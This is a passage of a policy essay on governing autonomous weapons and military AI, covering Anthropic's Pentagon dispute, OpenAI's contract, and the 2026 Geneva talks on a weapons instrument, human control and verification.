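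The bar on remote shutdown seems right whatever one thinks of Anthropic, because soldiers shouldn't depend on a system its maker can switch off in battle. It is less clear whether a contract term counts as an ability to prevent use. Anthropic could not enforce its limits technically, but a supplier might sue or decline to renew. The memorandum doesn't define what counts as a pattern of conduct, and Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) identifies the clause as one for suppliers to watch.

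Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that its ruling would discourage AI companies from setting safeguards at all, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A supplier may choose not to disclose its model's weaknesses if doing so could lose it every military contract. The Pentagon would then lose information it needs for its own reviews. The government can reply that Anthropic lost its place because it insisted on a contract term. The appeals court agreed, but Lin concluded that the government was punishing the company for its public criticism.

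OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting. OpenAI says the contract allows all lawful uses, but that its models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since the directive doesn't require a person to approve each strike, this restriction may forbid very little. OpenAI also said it would run the models only on remote servers, not on board weapons. This limit is firmer because a drone that lost its radio link could not use the models, but a server could still direct weapons that stayed connected. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater". His opinion deserves somewhat less weight because he was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business.

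### What a contract can add to doctrine

A supplier's contract can provide safeguards that doctrine cannot. Negotiating one involves the people who know most about how a model fails, before officers have to discover those failures themselves. The Pentagon can waive its own review or rewrite its doctrine, but it can't change a signed contract without the supplier's agreement. A contract's limits on use also apply to weapons that are exempt from senior review.

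But a contract is a poor way to control an attack. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, so it might never have learned that somebody had broken its terms, whereas a general can inspect a unit and punish an officer. The limits applied only to Anthropic's model, and the Pentagon escaped them by changing supplier. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare would also not have prevented most of the harm in the earlier cases, because people approved the strike on the school in Minab and Israeli officers approved the names that Lavender produced.

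The Pentagon has a better claim than its suppliers to set such limits, provided it really does make the decision and has test results in front of it. If each supplier wrote its own rules, a commander might have to work under several sets at once, and voters could change none of them. A rule that applied to every supplier would be better than either a private clause or no clause. For example, it could require the software's maker to state in writing, before any senior review, what it had tested, which failures it knew about and which uses it thought unsafe. The maker would have no veto and would not lose contracts for answering honestly. Michael or his successor could still approve the weapon, but would have to sign a reply to each warning. If the weapon later struck a bus, investigators would know what the maker had said and who had decided to go ahead.

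## The Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons

A treaty could set the same minimum rules for the armed forces of every country that joined it, whereas a supplier's contract covers one product and a directive covers one country's forces. Governments have discussed such a treaty in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The convention's detailed rules are in protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be another protocol.

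The convention has 128 member states, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal that all the others support. This helps to keep the big military powers in the negotiations, but it also lets each of them slow the talks down.

In 2016 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons created a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2023 they told it to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, so governments that disagreed about having one could work on the same text. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings over three years and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text.

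### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group finished on the night of 4 September with the agreement of all 128 members, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026). Its report is not binding. A week later, In den Bosch presented it at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. The elements he listed were a definition of the weapons, prohibitions and regulations based on the law of war, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility.

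Negotiators took years to agree on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December 2025 draft, defines it as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Acheson (2026) noted in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that this draft had brought back the word "identify". If a system has to perform all three tasks by itself to be covered, a government has another way to argue that its weapon is not covered, for instance because an analyst identified the target.

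Hours before the group adopted the report, In den Bosch said on record that the words "is capable of" make the definition depend on what a system can do rather than on what its designers intended. This reading is stricter than the American directive, under which the intended use matters.

He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the system counts as autonomous. The definition therefore covers the captain's loitering munition, which searches farmland for rocket launchers, but not a drone that can only follow a lorry its pilot has picked. It also excludes software that only recommends targets, so an instrument based on this definition would not have applied to Lavender in Gaza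 or to Maven before the strike on the school in Minab.

### What the experts removed

The remaining prohibitions add little to existing law. The ICRC's delegate told the September meeting that the report restates general principles and rules without turning them into guidance for people who develop and use the weapons. Earlier drafts went further, and the table lists provisions that the experts removed and what their absence would allow if governments copied the report into an instrument.

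| Provision in an earlier draft | What an instrument without it would leave open |
|---|---|
| No use of a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires | A state could field an unpredictable weapon until somebody showed that it broke the general rule against indiscriminate attacks |
| No manufacture, stockpiling or transfer of weapons that nobody could use lawfully | A state could build or export such a weapon without using it |
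| Use only against military objectives by nature, such as tanks and radars | A weapon could hunt for buses or pickup trucks that soldiers sometimes use |
| No significant change to mission parameters by the system without human intervention | Software could widen its own search area in flight |
| Legal review after significant changes to targeting functions | A state could retrain the software and rely on the old review |
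| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable functions | A state could field a weapon whose records do not show why it attacked a particular lorry |

The law of war would still apply in every row, and Panama's delegate insisted that nobody may read the elements as weakening it. But without the specific provisions, critics would have to argue each case from general rules, often after the strike.

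Some deletions had a technical reason. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, records In den Bosch's explanation for deleting the paragraph on manufacture. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. He therefore removed the paragraph and left the subject for future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the removal.

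The provision on mission parameters matters a great deal in the captain's case. If her munition finds no launcher in its 5 km² of farmland and widens the search to 20 km², the expected number of false matches rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the chance of at least one rises from 18% to about 55%. Nothing in the September elements appears to stop the munition from changing the careful limit she set.

### The words on judgement and control

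The report's central phrase is "control and human judgment". Delegations described both as necessary to comply with the law of war. Two earlier versions used firmer wording.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft would have prohibited using these weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement, so launching one with too little judgement would have been a violation in itself. The December 2025 draft said instead that such judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. This makes judgement a means of complying with the law. If a commander carelessly launched a munition that happened to hit a real launcher in an empty field, her government could argue that the result was lawful and that she had therefore exercised enough judgement.

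In March 2026 the American delegation opposed the term "human control" and reportedly proposed "good faith human judgment and care". The September phrase looks like a compromise, since it keeps the word "control" but applies "human" only to the judgement. A government could therefore try to argue that an electronic boundary or a self-destruct timer provides the control. France's delegate rejected that reading in advance, saying the report reaffirms that humans exercise control over autonomous systems.

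Italy's delegate added that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". A year earlier, In den Bosch had asked delegations whether control could come before the system selects a target (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*). If so, the captain who draws a box on the map exercises control. That is reasonable for a small box and a short flight. But "indirectly" could also cover an official who approved the design three years earlier, and the phrase alone sets no limit on how remote the human can be.

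Before joining the consensus, Türkiye recorded a narrow reading of the text. Its delegate said that "control" and "human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase. The second point is hard to dispute, since even the Red Cross does not ask for that. If other governments also believe the terms create no new legal standard, the agreed text will not change any country's doctrine.

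### Whether existing law is enough

Russia argues that the law of war already applies fully to autonomous weapons, that nobody has given a convincing reason for further bans, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The argument has some force. The law already forbids using a weapon in a town if it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. A new rule that forbids only unlawful attacks therefore seems redundant, and one that forbids lawful attacks might remove a weapon that would have spared civilians.

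Russia also told the September meeting that autonomy can significantly reduce harm. The United States has made a similar claim about accuracy. The UN General Assembly, in a resolution that warned of the weapons' risks, recognised that new technologies could help to protect civilians "in certain circumstances". A drone with a good camera and no crew on board to protect could wait longer before firing than the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado. It could also abort the attack if someone walked into view, provided its software recognised people reliably.

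The number of civilians killed depends on how many attacks an army launches as well as how accurate each one is. Suppose, with invented figures, that piloted drones hit the wrong object in 5% of attacks and autonomous drones in 3%. An army that replaces 100 piloted attacks with 100 autonomous ones makes two fewer mistakes. If it launches 200 attacks because it is no longer short of pilots, it makes six mistakes instead of five. Governments that defend autonomous weapons as more accurate should therefore publish both error rates and expected numbers of attacks, but so far they have published neither.

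The argument also works better against a total ban than against what most supporters of a treaty want, which is to prohibit some systems and regulate the rest. A drone that follows a target its pilot has chosen would remain legal, as would automatic missile defences. The dispute is sharper over weapons that target people, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban partly because a sensor may not recognise surrender. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also warns that police forces and criminals could acquire them. A state that believed its sentry gun could recognise surrender would dispute the first concern, but it would have to show that the gun could do so with real people in smoke and darkness.

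The claim that existing law suffices also depends on governments agreeing about what it requires. In *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), the United States asked when a decision-maker may rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective, and what should inform a proportionality assessment for weapons that select their own targets. These questions are central to the captain's decision, and the American delegate said in September 2026 that the experts still needed time to work out how existing rules apply. The United States would rather answer them through expert work and voluntary exchanges between governments. Austria fears that each country will then write its own answer. The convention's history slightly supports Austria's position, because governments added a protocol on blinding lasers even though the law already prohibited unnecessary suffering.

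Singapore objected on more practical grounds that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed outside it. This is probably the best reason to keep negotiating with Russia and the United States, though a weaker one if they use the time only to field more weapons. A treaty without them could still bind their allies and some exporters, and give officers in joint operations a written reason to refuse a strike.

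### China's narrow category

China supports rules in principle but has very narrowly defined the weapons it considers unacceptable. Its 2018 and 2022 working papers for the experts listed five characteristics of such weapons: the weapon is lethal; it operates without human intervention or control throughout its task; nobody can stop it once it starts; it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets; and it learns from its surroundings so that its abilities grow beyond what people expect.

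On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five, and almost nothing would qualify. The captain's munition has an off switch, so it would be acceptable even if it mistook half the lorries it saw for launchers. An army would have little use for a weapon that attacked anything and could not be stopped, so China could support a ban on this category without giving up any weapon it is likely to want. At the September meeting, its delegate briefly welcomed the report and asked for a mutually acceptable mandate reached by consensus.

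### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations had been growing. In 2025, 42 states, including 14 NATO members but not Britain, declared the draft elements ready for negotiation, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. By August 2026 more than 70 states had done so, including 66 members of the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution asking governments to negotiate an instrument. The ICRC counted 163 states in support.

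The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November for the Review Conference they hold every five years. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked them for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, because a deadline would make it harder for a few states to stall. Infocom reported that about 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Diplomats said that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and the delegates spent much of the last night arguing over a few words.

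The negotiators in Geneva finished after four in the morning on 21 November. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they will recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument "is still open", according to Anews. The Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. One diplomat from a country that supports new law called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

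The experts have moved from listing elements of an instrument to writing one, though states that oppose a treaty could have prevented this. Those states must still agree on every word and on the legal form, and any of them can refuse in 2028.

The resolution called for an instrument, so the 163 votes for it are not evidence that 163 states want a binding treaty. The General Assembly, which passed it, also includes many countries outside the convention. It can start negotiations by majority, which gives states an alternative to the convention's consensus process. Governments bypassed that process in a similar way when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and Singapore wants to avoid the same outcome.

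### What a state would have to write into its doctrine

If the instrument follows the September elements closely, most armed forces could comply by adding a few paragraphs to their doctrine. These would have to state that people remain responsible, that commanders exercise control and judgement, and that those who use a weapon can understand its likely effects. Britain and the United States already say most of this.

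The December 2025 draft would require more, and many of the states that want a treaty hope to restore its provisions. Under that draft, governments should limit a weapon's autonomous attacks by type of target, duration, area and number. They should also guard against automation bias and make sure that somebody can deactivate the weapon in time or that it disables itself. The draft explicitly lists doctrine among the guidance that a state should give its personnel.

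An army could turn this into an order of a few lines for the captain's munition. The munition may search an area of up to 5 km² for one hour and attack at most two rocket launchers and nothing else. It must not change these limits itself, and it disarms when the hour is over. Before launch, the captain records who last checked the area for civilians, and when.

The American directive already requires limits on time and area, so the cap on the number of attacks would be the main new requirement for the United States. None of the drafts sets figures, so one army could set an area limit of 5 km² and another 500 km², and both would claim to comply. Negotiators could reduce such differences by making each state justify its figures in the weapon's legal review.

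The agreement's legal form determines how long such an order would last. A minister can rewrite a doctrine based on a political declaration, but if the doctrine were based on a ratified protocol, the minister could tighten its limits but not drop them, even in a war that was going badly.

### How anybody could check

Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software searches for targets or only follows one that a pilot chose. A state could also install the searching version overnight. Checking compliance would therefore depend mostly on documents and on investigations after strikes.

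The easiest step is for governments to exchange their doctrine and legal review procedures. Both the United States and India favour exchanges of practice, so this could probably win consensus. The exchange would show what armies instruct their officers to do, but not whether the officers follow those instructions.

Investigators of a strike would need the weapon's record of who launched it, what limits they set, which software version it ran and what its camera captured. The December draft required states to have effective internal procedures for investigating incidents, but it did not provide for outside investigators, and an army that investigates itself may find little. The removal of the traceability requirement in September made the problem worse, because a state need not keep a usable record. During the Patriot shootings of 2003, the battalion's data recorders were reportedly not working.

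Governments will not hand over their targeting software, and Türkiye said explicitly that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. A partial answer is a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. An army could give a neutral body the fingerprints of its approved software, and of each mission record as soon as the mission ended. If a strike killed civilians, investigators with access to the original software and records could confirm that nobody had edited them since the army submitted the fingerprints. They could not rule out that the record was false from the start, or that the army had flown the mission without reporting it.

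If a state refuses to cooperate, investigators would have only the wreckage, and the code in it may be encrypted, unlike the code in the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia. An instrument could require weapons to carry a readable record that survives the explosion, but armies would resist this requirement because the enemy, who usually reaches the wreckage first, could read the record too.
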